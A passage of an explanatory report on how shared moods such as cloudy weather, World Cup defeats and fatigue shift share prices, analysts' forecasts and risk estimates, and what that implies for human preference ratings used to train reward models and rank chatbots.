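Hotel reviews also depend on memory. Customers write them after the stay, so rain on the day of writing may simply remind them of what was wrong with the hotel, such as a stained carpet. That would still be an effect of mood, but it would have limited relevance to raters who have the answer in front of them. It could matter more when users give a thumbs-up at the end of a long conversation, since they may remember only part of what the chatbot wrote.

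Tiredness is harder to rule out. In the diary study of 1,233 people, sunlight affected both how tired and how bad people felt, and it explained the effects of rain and air pressure on tiredness. A rater who marks answers down on a dark day may be sleepy, gloomy or both. The same uncertainty applies to Bing's night-time scores.

Nobody appears to have matched weather records to preference labels for AI training. A laboratory with raters in several cities could do so if it kept the time and approximate location of each label, but it would need very many labels because rain changes mood so little.

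Weather is also a poor guide to how large a shared shift could become. Raters in a worldwide pool have different weather on the same day, so most of its effect averages out, and even people on the same street react to it differently. An event such as a lost World Cup match could cause a larger shift because it reaches a whole country on the same evening.

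## Stock prices after sunshine and football defeats

A share price combines the judgements of many people, so it can show whether a shared mood survives averaging. In efficient-market theory, prices reflect the available facts about companies' future profits and move only when news arrives. Investors' independent moods should mostly cancel out, as raters' do. If prices fall when a whole country is gloomy and there is no relevant news, sentiment is the likely cause.

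The effects are small, so researchers measure them in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point. They try to remove ordinary price movements by calculating the abnormal return, which is the part of an investment's percentage gain or loss not explained by ordinary influences. If a country's share index falls by 0.8% on a day when researchers would expect a fall of 0.3% from the movement of world markets, the abnormal return is −0.5%, or −50 basis points.

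### Sunshine at the exchange

*Stock Prices and Wall Street Weather* (Saunders, 1993) compared New York's cloud cover with American share prices from 1927 to 1989. Krämer and Runde report its finding that, between 1962 and 1989, the Dow Jones index of large companies rose by an average of 0.065% on days with less than 20% cloud and fell by an average of 0.028% on completely overcast days, a gap of about 0.09 percentage points. Cloud cover in Manhattan has almost no bearing on the profits of companies that operate all over the country, so the gap is hard to explain as a response to news.

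Hirshleifer and Shumway (2001), in *Good Day Sunshine*, extended the test to 26 stock exchanges worldwide, using data from 1982 to 1997. They measured cloud cover near each exchange from 0 (clear) to 8 (overcast) and subtracted the usual cover for that week of the year to remove seasonal differences. The estimated gap between clear and overcast days was again 9 basis points. This is roughly what the markets gained on an average day, but about 5% of the standard deviation of daily returns. Cloud cover explained 0.02% of the variation in returns.

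For New York, they estimated an annualised return of 24.8% on perfectly sunny days and 8.7% on perfectly cloudy ones. These figures assume a whole year of one kind of weather, and the difference is about 6 basis points a day. After controlling for cloud cover, they found no detectable effect of rain or snow on the size of returns. This slightly weakens the mood explanation, since rain lowered mood in the call centres and ratings in the hotel reviews.

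Hirshleifer and Shumway also tested whether an investor could profit by buying the indices of cities with clear mornings and betting against those of cloudy cities. In their August 2001 draft, the market portfolio earned 28.1% a year, and an equally risky portfolio that also used the weather earned 30.7% if each change of position cost two basis points. At six basis points, the improvement was no longer statistically significant. The published version of *Good Day Sunshine* (2003) goes further and concludes that fairly modest costs eliminate the gains, because the strategy requires so much trading. The effect could therefore persist even if every professional trader knew about it.

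A later strategy by Dong and Tremblay seemed more profitable, with returns of up to 25% a year. But the Star Tribune reports that it would have made nothing in hot countries, the Americas or Asia, and that the calculation left out trading costs.

### Is the sunshine effect real?

Researchers have tried many possible mood variables, including day length, clock changes, air disasters and terrorist attacks. If they test 20 variables that have no effect, there is a 64% chance that at least one looks significant at the 5% level, and readers may never hear about the rest.

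Saunders's result showed some signs of this problem. Smith and Zurhellen (2015), in *Sunny Upside*, describe a critique by Trombley, who found that the result depended on comparing days of 0% to 20% cloud with days of 100% cloud. The high returns came entirely from days with 10% cloud. Cloudless days had the second-lowest average Dow return of the eleven cloud categories. Krämer and Runde could not reproduce the effect with Frankfurt data from 1960 to 1990.

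Hirshleifer and Shumway reply that the hypothesis came from psychology before anyone looked at the prices, and that their 26 exchanges provide a new test of it. The first point is not very strong, because people can find a psychological story for almost any mood variable. The second is better, since returns were lower on cloudier days in 18 of the 26 cities. That would happen by chance about 4% of the time if the cities were independent, and the combined estimate was much stronger statistically, although few cities showed a significant effect on their own.

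Smith and Zurhellen still found the effect in New York data from 1948 to 2013, though they had expected it to vanish in a longer series. The table converts their estimates for a broad index of American shares into the gap between a clear and an overcast day.

| Period | Gap in favour of clear days, in basis points | Chance of a gap at least this large, in either direction, if cloud had no effect | Earlier studies of the same New York data |
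|---|---|---|---|
| 1948–1981 | 3.5 | 6% | Saunders |
| 1982–1997 | 7.4 | 2% | Saunders (to 1989); Hirshleifer and Shumway |
| 1998–2013 | 4.6 | 34% | Neither |
| 1948–2013 | 4.5 | 0.4% | Partly both |

The years after 1997 are the only ones that neither earlier study covered. The result for those years is not significant, and the data are compatible with anything from a 14-point advantage for clear days to a 5-point disadvantage. But the estimated gap is as large as in the full period, so the effect may not have disappeared.

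This uncertainty is hard to avoid. If daily returns vary as much as they did across the 26 exchanges, a researcher needs about 5,000 clear days and 5,000 overcast days to have a good chance of detecting a gap of 9 basis points. Collecting that many days from a single exchange would take 40 years, even if every day were completely clear or completely overcast. Hirshleifer and Shumway found a weak effect in New York from 1982 to 1989 and a strong one from 1990 to 1997, but they think the effect could have been the same in both periods.

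It is also unclear whose mood the clouds would affect. Loughran and Schultz point out that orders reach the New York exchange from all over the world, so most of the people placing them have different weather. Goetzmann and Zhu (2003), in *Rain or Shine*, examined the accounts of individual investors in five American cities and found that they traded much the same on cloudy and sunny days. If mood explains the New York effect, it may be the mood of people who work at or near the exchange, such as the dealers who quote prices.

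Goetzmann and his colleagues later compared cloud cover with a monthly survey of investor sentiment, according to Yale Alumni Magazine's *Stormy weather*. In bad weather, both individual and professional investors were more pessimistic about whether shares were worth their price. The effect of cloud on prices across the whole market was minuscule. A survey answer is much closer to an absolute rating than a share price is, because it is one person's answer to one question.

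### The day after a defeat

It is easier to tell whose mood a football defeat affects than whose mood sunshine affects. In *Sports Sentiment and Stock Returns*, Edmans, García and Norli (2007) ran an event study of international matches. They estimated how each country's share index would ordinarily have moved, given world markets, its own recent returns and the day of the week. They then subtracted this estimate from the actual return on the first trading day after each match and averaged the differences.

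After a defeat in the elimination stage of the World Cup, the losing country's stock index returned 49 basis points less than expected, or $4.9 billion in a market worth $1 trillion. The effect was stronger after more important matches and for small companies' shares. Returns were also lower than expected after defeats in international cricket, rugby and basketball.

Wins had no matching effect. One explanation is that a knockout defeat ends a team's tournament, while a win only takes it to the next match. Supporters also tend to expect their team to win, so a victory may bring relief more than delight.

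A defeat might lower share prices for economic reasons instead. Bars and broadcasters lose business when the home team goes out, and unhappy employees may get less done. But investors know before the match that their team might lose, so the price should already include part of the expected damage. If these losses were the cause, a surprising defeat should lower prices more than a predictable one. Edmans and colleagues used ratings of the teams' strength to adjust for the expected result, and concluded that lost revenue and productivity could not explain the fall. The lack of a gain after wins also counts against an economic explanation, since a team that stays in the tournament brings in more business.

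The size of the World Cup effect is less certain than its direction. Each tournament from 1986 to 2022 had only 16 knockout matches, and not every losing country had a stock market with good data. If the sample contained 50 knockout defeats and returns varied as much as in the sunshine study, the margin of error would be about 44 basis points either way. The results from other sports make it less likely that the effect is due to chance, although the same researchers chose the sports and the method.

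### A country's mood in its music

Important defeats are rare, and the football study assumes that they change investors' moods. *Music Sentiment and Stock Returns Around the World* (Edmans, Fernandez-Perez and colleagues, 2022) estimated mood daily from the songs people played on Spotify. Spotify's software scores how positive a song sounds, from 0 to 1, after training on 5,000 songs that people had scored. For each day and country, the researchers averaged the scores of the 200 most popular songs, giving more weight to those with more plays. Their data covered 40 countries from 2017 to 2020.

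People sometimes play cheerful songs because they feel miserable, which would make music a misleading measure of mood. To check, the researchers compared the music with other influences on mood. It became less positive in cloudier weather, at times of year when moods usually worsen, and when governments tightened COVID-19 restrictions. These are national averages, so they don't show that any particular investor's music matched their mood.

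When a country's music score rose by one standard deviation, its share index returned 8.1 basis points more in the same week and 7.0 less in the next, so almost all of the gain disappeared. If good economic news had made people cheerful and also raised share prices, the prices should have stayed up. Rising prices might themselves have improved people's mood, which could explain the first week but less easily the second, since the researchers also adjusted for past returns.

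The relationship was stronger in countries that restricted short selling at the start of the pandemic. A short seller borrows shares, sells them and hopes to buy them back more cheaply, so a ban stops some people from betting against prices they think are too high. But governments did not choose the bans at random, so the countries that adopted them may have differed in other ways.

### Shares that are hard to value

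The studies above mostly concern whole markets. In 2006, Malcolm Baker and Jeffrey Wurgler asked which shares sentiment affects most. They inferred sentiment from an index that captures what several measures of market behaviour have in common. These measures include trading volume, the number of companies selling shares to the public for the first time, how much those shares gain on their first day, and the closed-end fund discount. A closed-end fund owns a portfolio of shares, and its own shares often trade for less than the portfolio is worth. A large discount may mean that investors are pessimistic.

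Edmans, Fernandez-Perez and colleagues object that such measures may reflect economic facts rather than sentiment. Trading and new listings also increase when business is good. Baker and Wurgler tried to address this with a second version of their index that removes the influence of economic conditions such as industrial growth and recessions, but it corrects only for the conditions they measured.

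They found that after periods of high sentiment, shares in small, young, unprofitable and volatile companies earned relatively low returns. After periods of low sentiment, such shares did relatively well. They interpret this to mean that optimism had made these shares too expensive and pessimism had made them too cheap. Investors can estimate the value of an established water company from decades of profits and dividends. A young company with no profits might be worth a fortune or nothing, so an investor's mood can influence the estimate more.

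The other studies mostly fit this pattern. The football effect was stronger among small companies. The Evidence-Based Investor reports that Bradrania and Gao found a weather effect concentrated in lottery-like shares, speculative shares with a small chance of a large gain. This weather effect appeared mainly after good weather, whereas the football effect appeared only after defeats, so it isn't clear whether good or bad moods matter more. In Smith and Zurhellen's data, giving small companies more weight widened the gap in returns between the sunniest and cloudiest tenths of days from 8 to 10 basis points. However, their main estimates were almost the same for all three indices.

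Shares that are hard to value are usually also hard to bet against. They are expensive to trade and difficult to borrow, and their prices can swing wildly before a bet pays off. Sentiment may affect these shares more at the start because they are hard to value, or traders may take longer to correct the error because the shares are hard to bet against. Baker and Wurgler's results are compatible with both explanations. Hirshleifer and Shumway cite psychological research that independently supports the first, showing that mood has its strongest effect on abstract judgements for which people lack concrete information.

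### From prices to ratings

If these effects are real, averaging across many investors doesn't cancel out a shared mood, and averaging across many raters might not either. Mood would probably also have more influence on ratings of items that are hard to assess. A rater can check whether a chatbot added two numbers correctly, but can't check in the same way whether a poem is moving or career advice is wise. Both points are inferences from markets, and nobody has shown either with AI ratings.

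A mood that lowers all share prices by the same percentage leaves their order unchanged, much as a level shift leaves the order of ratings unchanged. Baker and Wurgler's result is more worrying for a leaderboard, because sentiment raised some shares relative to others. A cheerful rating pool might similarly become more generous to imaginative answers than to factual ones, which would help models that are better at imaginative writing.

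We can learn little about any one person from the size of a price effect. If a price were simply the average of investors' valuations, a fall of 49 basis points could mean that everyone valued the market 0.49% lower, or that one investor in ten valued it 4.9% lower and the others did not change their minds. Real prices are even harder to interpret, because people who trade more money have more influence and those who do not trade have very little. A rating company has better evidence because it can look at each rater's scores separately.

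Traders can also profit by correcting a price. If gloom has made shares too cheap, a trader who notices can buy them, which pushes the price back up. An annotator who suspects that colleagues were too harsh after a football match has nothing to gain by scoring the next answer more generously, and usually cannot see the other scores. Checks against known answers might catch careless work, but they don't reward annotators for correcting the effect of a shared mood.

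Errors caused by mood may also last longer in ratings than in share prices. Last week's share price has little influence once a new one replaces it, but a label from last week can remain in a training dataset with the same weight as every other label. Markets do not always make mood effects smaller, though. A rising price can attract more buyers, who push it higher still, while raters who work separately cannot influence each other in this way.

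The football study suggests a simple test for AI companies. After an important match, a company could measure how far scores from raters in the losing country moved from their usual level, then subtract any change among raters in countries that did not play. The remainder would be an abnormal rating. If defeats lower scores but wins do not raise them, having raters in both competing countries would not cancel the shift. For example, if 30% of labels came from the losing country and scores there fell by 0.2 points, the overall average would drop by 0.06 points.

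## Financial analysts and other forecasters

A share price does not reveal what any one investor thought. Financial analysts, who study companies on behalf of banks and brokerages, leave a better record. They publish forecasts of each company's earnings per share, which is its profit divided by the number of its shares. Every forecast has a named author and a date, and the company later reports what it earned, so researchers can measure how far the forecast missed and in which direction:

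forecast error = forecast − actual result

If a company earns $2.00 a share, forecasts of $2.10 and $1.90 are equally inaccurate, but the first was optimistic and the second pessimistic. A mood that makes analysts pessimistic should lower their forecasts, while one that makes them careless should produce larger errors in both directions. These effects are much harder to separate in human ratings of AI answers, because no correct score is announced later, as a company's earnings are.

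A forecast's error doesn't by itself show whether mood affected the forecast. If a recession begins after analysts publish, most of their forecasts will turn out too high, however sensible they were at the time. A bad mood can also make a forecast more accurate. If analysts usually forecast earnings of $2.10 a share for companies that earn $2.00, a bad mood that lowers the forecast by six cents brings it closer to the actual figure. Researchers therefore need a comparison, and a good one is another analyst's forecast for the same company, made at the same time.

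### The same news in different weather

In a study published in 2017, Ed deHaan, Joshua Madsen and Joseph Piotroski compared analysts who followed the same company from different cities, where some might read its earnings announcement on a rainy day and others on a sunny one. In an account for the University of Minnesota (2018), Madsen explained that analysts were less likely to issue a report when it was rainy, snowy or cloudy where they worked, and that those who did issue one took longer. Their forecasts of future earnings were also more pessimistic than those of analysts in better weather.

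Published summaries differ on how much bad weather reduces analysts' activity. Hull Tactical's *Weather and Markets* (2024) reports that one standard deviation of worse weather made analysts 5% less likely to change a forecast. At that rate, an analyst who normally responds to 60 of 100 announcements would respond to 57. Elfenbein's *The Impact of Bad Weather on Analysts* (2015) reports a drop of 9% to 18% for analysts in bad weather compared with those in good weather. His figures predate the published paper and use a different comparison, so the two summaries may not conflict.

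The slower work and the pessimism need separate explanations. A snowstorm can delay an analyst's commute without affecting their mood, although deHaan and his colleagues concluded that physically disruptive weather did not explain their results. The pessimism is harder to attribute to travel, but it could reflect which analysts respond, since fewer do so in bad weather and those who do may be unusual. If analysts with bad news to add publish anyway and the rest wait a few days, the average forecast falls even if nobody's mood has changed. The same uncertainty about who chooses to respond arose with rainy-day hotel reviews.

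### Smog and hurricanes

Dong, Fisman and colleagues (2019) studied Chinese analysts who visited the companies they covered. The analysts' forecasts were more than 1 percentage point lower, relative to the profits the companies went on to make, when the air on the day of the visit was severely polluted than when it was good or excellent. If the smog had been a real sign of trouble, such as a coming crackdown on polluting factories, profits should have fallen too, and the forecasts would not have been too low.

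The effect appeared only in forecasts issued in the weeks just after a visit, which Dong and colleagues take as a sign that mood played a role. But a mood rarely lasts for weeks. The analysts may have formed a poor impression of the company while in a bad mood and relied on it until the memory faded. Raters who score an answer right after reading it would have less time to rely on an old impression.

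Pollution also had less effect when analysts from different brokerages visited on the same day. They all breathed the same air, so averaging their forecasts would not have removed a shared shift. The researchers suggest that hearing several points of view corrected some of the bias. Alternatively, companies that attract several brokerages at once may be easier to forecast. If discussion was the reason, people who rate AI outputs alone don't get that benefit.

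A hurricane affects analysts far more than smog does, but its effect on their forecasts is weaker evidence about mood, because surviving a disaster can permanently change what a person believes about risk. Bourveau and Law (2021), in *Analysts in the eye of the storm see clouds on the horizon*, found that analysts who had lived through a deadly hurricane issued less optimistic forecasts, even for companies the storm had not directly affected. They ruled out differences in effort as the cause.

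Studies differ on whether analysts' forecasts become more or less accurate after disasters. In *Climatic Disasters and Distracted Analysts*, Mao, Tan and Zhang (2023) examined 30,270 forecasts around 22 major American disasters. Analysts in the disaster zones made less accurate forecasts for three months and tended to repeat their old ones, which Mao, Tan and Zhang attribute to distraction. In a 2024 working paper, Faralli reports more accurate forecasts after extreme weather and attributes the improvement to analysts gathering more information. But analysts who had been too optimistic could also become more accurate just by becoming less optimistic, without gathering more information.

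### When the whole market is cheerful

Comparing analysts with one another can show the effect of local weather, but not of a sentiment they all share. Hribar and McInnis (2012), in *Investor Sentiment and Analysts' Earnings Forecast Errors*, instead compared analysts' errors in periods of high and low investor sentiment. When sentiment was high, analysts' forecasts of the next year's earnings and of long-term growth were relatively more optimistic for companies that are uncertain or hard to value.

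The result fits, and helps to explain, the evidence that sentiment had most effect on the share prices of young, unprofitable and volatile companies. When Hribar and McInnis added analysts' errors to a statistical model that used sentiment to predict share returns, the errors accounted for a sizeable part of what sentiment had seemed to predict. Investors may have paid too much for these shares partly because they expected profits that never came. However, Kaplanski and Levy (2017) found that sentiment affected forecasts for profitable companies more than for loss-making ones, the opposite of what the share-price results suggest.

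The main weakness of any such study is that sentiment changes slowly, so even decades of data contain only a few distinct periods of high sentiment. If hard-to-value companies happened to run into unexpected trouble after two or three of those periods, the forecasts would look biased in hindsight. Collecting thousands of forecasts from the same boom does not remove this risk, because a single recession can make all of them wrong.

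Analysts might also publish optimistic forecasts that they do not believe, perhaps to please clients or the companies they cover. Hribar and McInnis considered this unlikely after further tests. *Investor sentiment and management earnings forecast bias* supports their view with evidence that company managers' own annual earnings forecasts were more optimistic when sentiment was high and more pessimistic when it was low. Managers have no obvious reason to talk down an already depressed share price. They also know more about their companies than outsiders do, so inside knowledge does not seem to prevent the bias.

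In a University of Iowa press release reposted by Therapy Toronto, Hribar suggests that analysts who are unsure about a company subconsciously assume it will do about as well as they expect the rest of the market to do. A person in any mood could take this shortcut, and neither study shows that the forecasters felt cheerful. An AI rater who can't tell whether an answer about tax law is correct might similarly fall back on whatever people currently think of chatbots. If this inference is right, the least confident raters should move most with public opinion, so it would help to record how confident raters are.

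### The second forecast of the day

Analysts sometimes issue several forecasts in a day, which makes it possible to study fatigue as well. Hirshleifer, Levi and colleagues (2018), in *Decision Fatigue and Heuristic Analyst Forecasts*, whose final version appeared in 2019, used 386,924 forecasts from 2002 to 2015. They measured accuracy against other analysts who covered the same company:

relative accuracy = (median error of all analysts − this analyst's error) / standard deviation of the errors

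Errors are absolute values. If the median error is 10 cents, an analyst's error is 14 cents and the standard deviation is 8 cents, the analyst's relative accuracy is −0.5. The table shows the average change between the first and second forecasts of the day.

| Measure | Change from first to second forecast |
|---|---|
| Relative accuracy | 0.089 standard deviations lower |
| Chance that the forecast lies between the analyst's old forecast and the consensus | 2.3 percentage points higher |
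| Chance that the analyst reissues an old forecast unchanged | 6.4 percentage points higher |
| Chance that the forecast ends in a zero or a five | 0.3 percentage points higher |

These averages compare different people on different days. About two-thirds of the forecasts were the analyst's only one that day, so they cannot show a change within the day. When the researchers compared forecasts by the same analyst on the same day, relative accuracy fell by 0.067 standard deviations for each unit of the natural logarithm of the forecast's position. That logarithm rises by 0.69 from the first forecast to the second, so accuracy fell by about 0.05 standard deviations between them, roughly half the figure in the table.

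The main objection to the study is that the analysts chose the order of their forecasts and may have started with the companies they knew best. Hirshleifer and colleagues cannot entirely rule this out. But the companies that came first tended to be smaller and followed by fewer analysts, which should have made the early forecasts harder. The results also held when the researchers removed forecasts that followed an earnings announcement, and when they looked at mornings and afternoons separately.

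Researchers disagree more broadly about whether making decisions wears people out at all. Hirshleifer and colleagues acknowledge that a large experiment across many laboratories found no discernible effect, and NBER's *Behavioral Biases of Analysts and Investors* calls the existence of decision fatigue controversial. The forecasts are useful evidence because they come from experts doing their normal jobs, but nobody asked the analysts how tired they were.

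The study measured the size of analysts' errors, not their direction, so it does not show whether they became gloomier as they tired. Tired analysts moved towards the consensus and their own old forecasts, while Bing's raters moved towards "good" as their sessions went on. Both groups may have been choosing the answer that was easiest to defend. If so, fatigue could raise scores on one rating task and lower them on another, depending on which answer seems safest.

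### Fear and anger move estimates in opposite directions

Psychologists can induce a mood and then ask for a forecast, whereas analysts' work doesn't show what they felt. In 1983, Eric Johnson and Amos Tversky had people read short newspaper-style stories, some of them about a tragic death, and then estimate how common various causes of death were. The sad stories raised people's estimates about as much for causes unrelated to the story as for similar ones, and a happy story lowered their estimates.

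The unrelated causes make this a test of mood. If a story about a death from leukaemia had raised only the estimates for cancer, the reason might have been that readers learned something or remembered other cases. But a story about leukaemia contains no information about how many people die in floods. The obvious conclusion was that bad moods make the world seem more dangerous and good moods make it seem safer.

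After the attacks of September 11, 2001, another group of psychologists tested whether this depends on the kind of bad feeling. They used pilot tests to find news clips about the attacks that made people afraid and others that made them angry, as they recall in *Security Perception* (Schneier on Security, 2008). *Effects of Fear and Anger on Perceived Risks of Terrorism* (Jennifer Lerner and colleagues, 2003) reports that fear raised estimates of risk and anger lowered them in a representative sample of 973 Americans. The same pattern held for the emotions people already had before the experiment.

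The researchers had predicted the difference between fear and anger from appraisal-tendency theory, which holds that each emotion leads people to interpret events in a particular way. Frightened people feel uncertain and not in control, which makes danger seem likely. Angry people feel surer about what happened and who caused it, and more able to act. A theory that ranks moods only from bad to good cannot explain the result, because it would predict that both emotions, being unpleasant, raise estimates. Small, Lerner and Fischhoff, in *Emotion Priming and Attributions for Terrorism*, found another difference between unpleasant emotions in the same national study. People primed to feel angry named more causes of the attacks than people primed to feel sad.

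This is a problem for anyone who asks raters to report their mood on a scale from bad to good. Suppose half of the unhappy raters are anxious and score requests 5 points too harmful, while the other half are angry and score them 5 points too harmless. The unhappy group's average would match everyone else's, and the company would conclude that mood has no effect. Qiu and colleagues grouped irritated crowd workers with sad ones, so opposite effects could have cancelled out in their study too. However, nobody has shown that anger lowers harm ratings of AI answers, and an angry rater might well be harsher about an answer that annoys them.

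The experiment is a limited test of incidental feelings because the clips and the risks were both about terrorism. The fear was therefore partly an integral feeling, and a frightening clip might also have contained facts about the danger. Men also gave less pessimistic estimates than women, and differences in emotion explained 60% to 80% of that gap. If a rating pool gained more men between two months, its average could move as though the mood had changed.

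The forecasts were far too high. The Washington Post's *More Afraid Than We Should Be* (2003) reports that people gave themselves a 20% chance of being directly affected by a terrorist attack within a year, and the average American a 48% chance. For the lower figure to be right, attacks would have had to affect more than 50 million people directly. The two figures are also inconsistent, because in a representative sample, people's estimates of their own risk should average out at roughly the risk to the average American. This kind of consistency check does not require waiting for an outcome, so it could also work for ratings.

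Emotion did not explain every difference between the estimates. *Judged Terror Risk and Proximity to the World Trade Center* (Fischhoff, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2003) used the same sample and found that living within 100 miles of the World Trade Center was related to people's estimates of terror risks but not of routine risks such as other violent crime. General gloom should have affected both. People near New York may have had good reason to think they were more likely to be targets. A follow-up a year later, *Evolving Judgments of Terror Risks* (Fischhoff, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2005), found that risk judgements had changed in line with the experiences people reported. The same team ran both studies, so the follow-up is not an independent replication.

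### Tournaments, prediction markets and wishful thinking

Forecasting tournaments look ideal for this kind of research because participants give probabilities for hundreds of events, and the organisers record who made each forecast and when. Suppose forecasters give a 30% chance to each of 200 unwelcome events, and only 20% of them happen. The forecasts would be 10 percentage points too pessimistic, with a margin of error of about 5.5 points if the events were independent. A researcher could check whether the gap was wider for forecasts made on days when the participants were anxious. Nobody appears to have published such a test for tournaments in general or for forecasts about AI.

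Prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, are less suitable. As with shares, traders can profit by correcting a price distorted by gloom, so a small mood effect might appear in individual forecasts but not in the price.

Researchers would also have to separate mood from wishful thinking, which is believing that something is more likely because you want it to happen. A football supporter can wishfully expect their team to win even on a miserable day, and a good mood may make them more confident still. If supporters of both teams cheer up on the same day, their forecasts for the match could move in opposite directions and leave the average unchanged. Questions in which people have no stake, such as rainfall in another country, are therefore a better test of mood, which should change those forecasts too.

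This matters for forecasts about AI because many forecasters have a stake in the result. Someone who owns shares in an AI company may hope for rapid progress, and someone who fears for their job may hope for delay. Forecasts about the distant future, like ratings, also can't yet be checked against an outcome.

### Separating sentiment from information

A correlation between forecasts and public opinion is not evidence of bias, because both may be responding to the same news. If factories start hiring again, it is reasonable for consumers to become more hopeful and for analysts to raise their forecasts.

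Walther and Willis (2013), in *Do investor expectations affect sell-side analysts' forecast bias and forecast accuracy?*, dealt with this by splitting a survey of American consumers' expectations into the part that economic conditions could explain and the remainder, which they counted as sentiment. If the survey rises by 10 points and economic conditions account for 6, the other 4 are sentiment. Analysts were most optimistic and least accurate when sentiment was high. Long-range forecasts from company managers reduced the effect on optimism, perhaps because they gave analysts something more specific to rely on.

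Like Baker and Wurgler's corrected index, this method accounts only for the conditions on its list, so some of what it labels sentiment may be consumers' knowledge. Walther and Willis could check for this by comparing the forecasts with actual earnings, since knowledge should have made the forecasts more accurate. A company could split its users' satisfaction the same way, by subtracting the part explained by harder prompts and newer models, but it would have no outcome like earnings to check the result against.

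Other methods depend less on knowing the right answer. The table shows how each would apply to AI ratings.

| Method | Example from forecasting | Would it work for ratings with no later outcome? |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the judgement with what happened | Analysts' errors and investor sentiment | No, except for items with a checkable answer, such as code that must pass tests |
| Subtract what known facts explain | Walther and Willis on consumer expectations | Partly, because unmeasured facts remain |
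| Give people the same information under different conditions | Analysts in different weather reading one announcement | Yes, if raters in different places score the same answers at the same time |
| Ask about something the news cannot affect | Johnson and Tversky's unrelated causes of death | Yes, with stored answers on unrelated subjects |
| Check whether the shift fades | Dong and colleagues on polluted site visits | Yes, if raters score the same answers again later |
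| Assign the feeling at random | Lerner and colleagues' news clips | Yes, and this gives the clearest evidence of cause |

Suppose ratings fall in the week that newspapers report a chatbot giving dangerous medical advice. Raters who now check medical answers more strictly have learned something useful. But the news has no bearing on whether boiling water kills yeast, so sentiment becomes a more likely cause if scores for a stored answer about bread fall by the same amount. Raters may instead have decided to check every answer more carefully. The company could look at whether they caught more planted mistakes that week. It could also have the bread answer scored again a month later to see whether the change had lasted.

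## How shifted ratings reach a reward model or a leaderboard

No later outcome corrects a preference label, so any error in it carries into the reward model or leaderboard. Some of that error cancels out, and a little algebra shows which part.

### Which shifts cancel

Suppose someone asks two chatbots for comments on a job application. The accurate reply lists every mistake and earns 6 out of 7 for accuracy and 4 for warmth. The warm reply is encouraging but misses some mistakes, and earns 4 and 6. If w is the weight that a rater gives to warmth and m is the amount that mood adds to every score, the overall score of either reply is:

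score = (1 − w) × accuracy + w × warmth + m

A rater who weights the two qualities equally gives both replies 5 on an ordinary day, so they are tied. The gap between them is:

warm − accurate = [4(1 − w) + 6w + m] − [6(1 − w) + 4w + m] = 4w − 2

The level shift m cancels out. A rater who feels half a point more generous gives both replies 5.5 and still has no preference between them. In absolute ratings the half-point remains, and it distorts the comparison when the two replies are scored at different times, as with the two search engines rated at different hours.

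A mood shift may not cancel out even when a rater sees both replies together. On Arena, a voter in a harsh mood might choose "both are bad" for two replies that would usually pass. The top of a rating scale can also shrink the gap between two scores. If two answers deserve 6.8 and 6.2 on a seven-point scale, a rater who feels half a point more generous can give them only 7 and 6.7, so the gap shrinks from 0.6 to 0.3. If a developer compares replies using separate scores, one from Monday and one from Thursday, each score still contains its own day's shift.

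A weight shift does not cancel, because w is still in the formula for the gap. If the weight on warmth rises from 50% to 53%, the accurate reply's score falls to 4.94 and the warm reply's rises to 5.06. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, that gap of 0.12 gives the warm reply a 53% chance of winning. The average of the two scores is still 5, so a company that watched only its raters' average score would miss the shift. The closest evidence that conditions can cause such a shift in real decisions comes from the admissions reviewers, who seemed to value social qualities more on sunny days.

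An effort shift pulls preferences towards chance. If a rater guesses on a share g of comparisons, a true preference p becomes:

recorded preference = (1 − g) × p + g × 0.5

When raters sometimes guess at random, scores move closer together and large gaps shrink the most, but ties remain ties and the better answer still wins more often than not. If 20% of ratings are random guesses, a 71% preference falls to 67%, and the gap in Bradley–Terry scores falls from 0.90 to 0.70. A 99% preference falls to 89%, and its gap falls from 4.6 to 2.1. A reward model trained on such ratings would underestimate how bad the worst answers are.

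In practice, carelessness may affect some judgments more than others. A rater can see at a glance that a reply about a job application is friendly, but has to read the application to find out whether the reply missed something. Someone who skims will judge warmth almost as well as usual and accuracy much worse. Their choices will then make it look as though they care more about warmth, even if their values have not changed.

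### From stressed raters to a trained chatbot

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk trace a weight shift of this kind from the raters to the finished chatbot. Their hypothesis concerns "rater state", which is broader than mood because it includes a person's feelings, attention and ability to cope. The strain they have in mind could also last much longer than a mood. Their parameter values are illustrative rather than measured.

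In the earlier example, 20% of the labels (f) come from raters who are 15 percentage points (d) more likely to choose a certain kind of answer. This shifts an even split by f × d, or 3 percentage points, to 53 to 47. In the job-application example, those raters would have to raise the weight they give to warmth from 50% to about 65%, which is a large change.

A reward model that fits the new preference exactly will widen the gap between the two answers by:

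ln(0.53 / 0.47) − ln(0.50 / 0.50) = 0.12

Developers then train the chatbot on these rewards, usually subtracting a penalty for departing from the starting model, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If λ is the strength of the penalty, the shift multiplies the odds of the warm answer relative to the accurate one by exp(0.12/λ). The table assumes the chatbot can give only these two kinds of answer.

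| Penalty λ | Odds of the warm answer multiply by | Warm answers, if 50% without the shift | Warm answers, if 1% without the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.13 | 53% | 1.1% |
| 0.1 | 3.3 | 77% | 3.2% |

With a penalty λ of 1, the chatbot reproduces the raters' 53 to 47 split. With a penalty of 0.1, it gives the warm answer more than three-quarters of the time, although raters only slightly preferred it. These values are examples and don't represent any particular company's typical settings, since the effect of λ also depends on the scale of the rewards.

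Training exaggerates genuine preferences in the same way, which limits the damage from mood. Suppose raters normally choose the accurate answer 60% of the time. With a penalty of 0.1 and a starting model that gives both answers equally often, training would favour the accurate answer by about 58 to 1. If the shift reduced the raters' preference to 57%, the odds would still be about 17 to 1. So a small shift again matters most when raters are almost evenly split, especially if the starting model doesn't strongly favour either answer.

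The 15-point shift cannot apply to every comparison, because when raters already choose the warm answer 90% of the time, that rate can rise by at most 10 points. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk allow d to vary with the prompt. Another option is to assume that the altered state adds a fixed amount to the warm answer's score. An amount that raises 50% to 65% would raise 90% to 94%. With a fifth of raters affected, the reward gap would still grow by about 0.10, so the result does not depend much on this assumption.

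Correlated errors leave f × d unchanged, but they reduce the number of independent judgements, which makes the shift harder to measure. With 1,000 independent labels on an evenly split question, the standard error is 1.6 percentage points, so a 3-point shift is just about detectable. If correlation leaves the equivalent of 48 independent labels, the standard error is 7.2 points and the same shift can't be distinguished from noise.

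Correlation also undermines a common quality check, agreement between raters. Two raters who are indifferent between the answers will agree half the time. If both are in a state that makes them choose the warm answer 65% of the time, they will agree 54.5% of the time (0.65² + 0.35²). The check would therefore rate the affected pair slightly higher than the unaffected one.

### Five predictions without rater data

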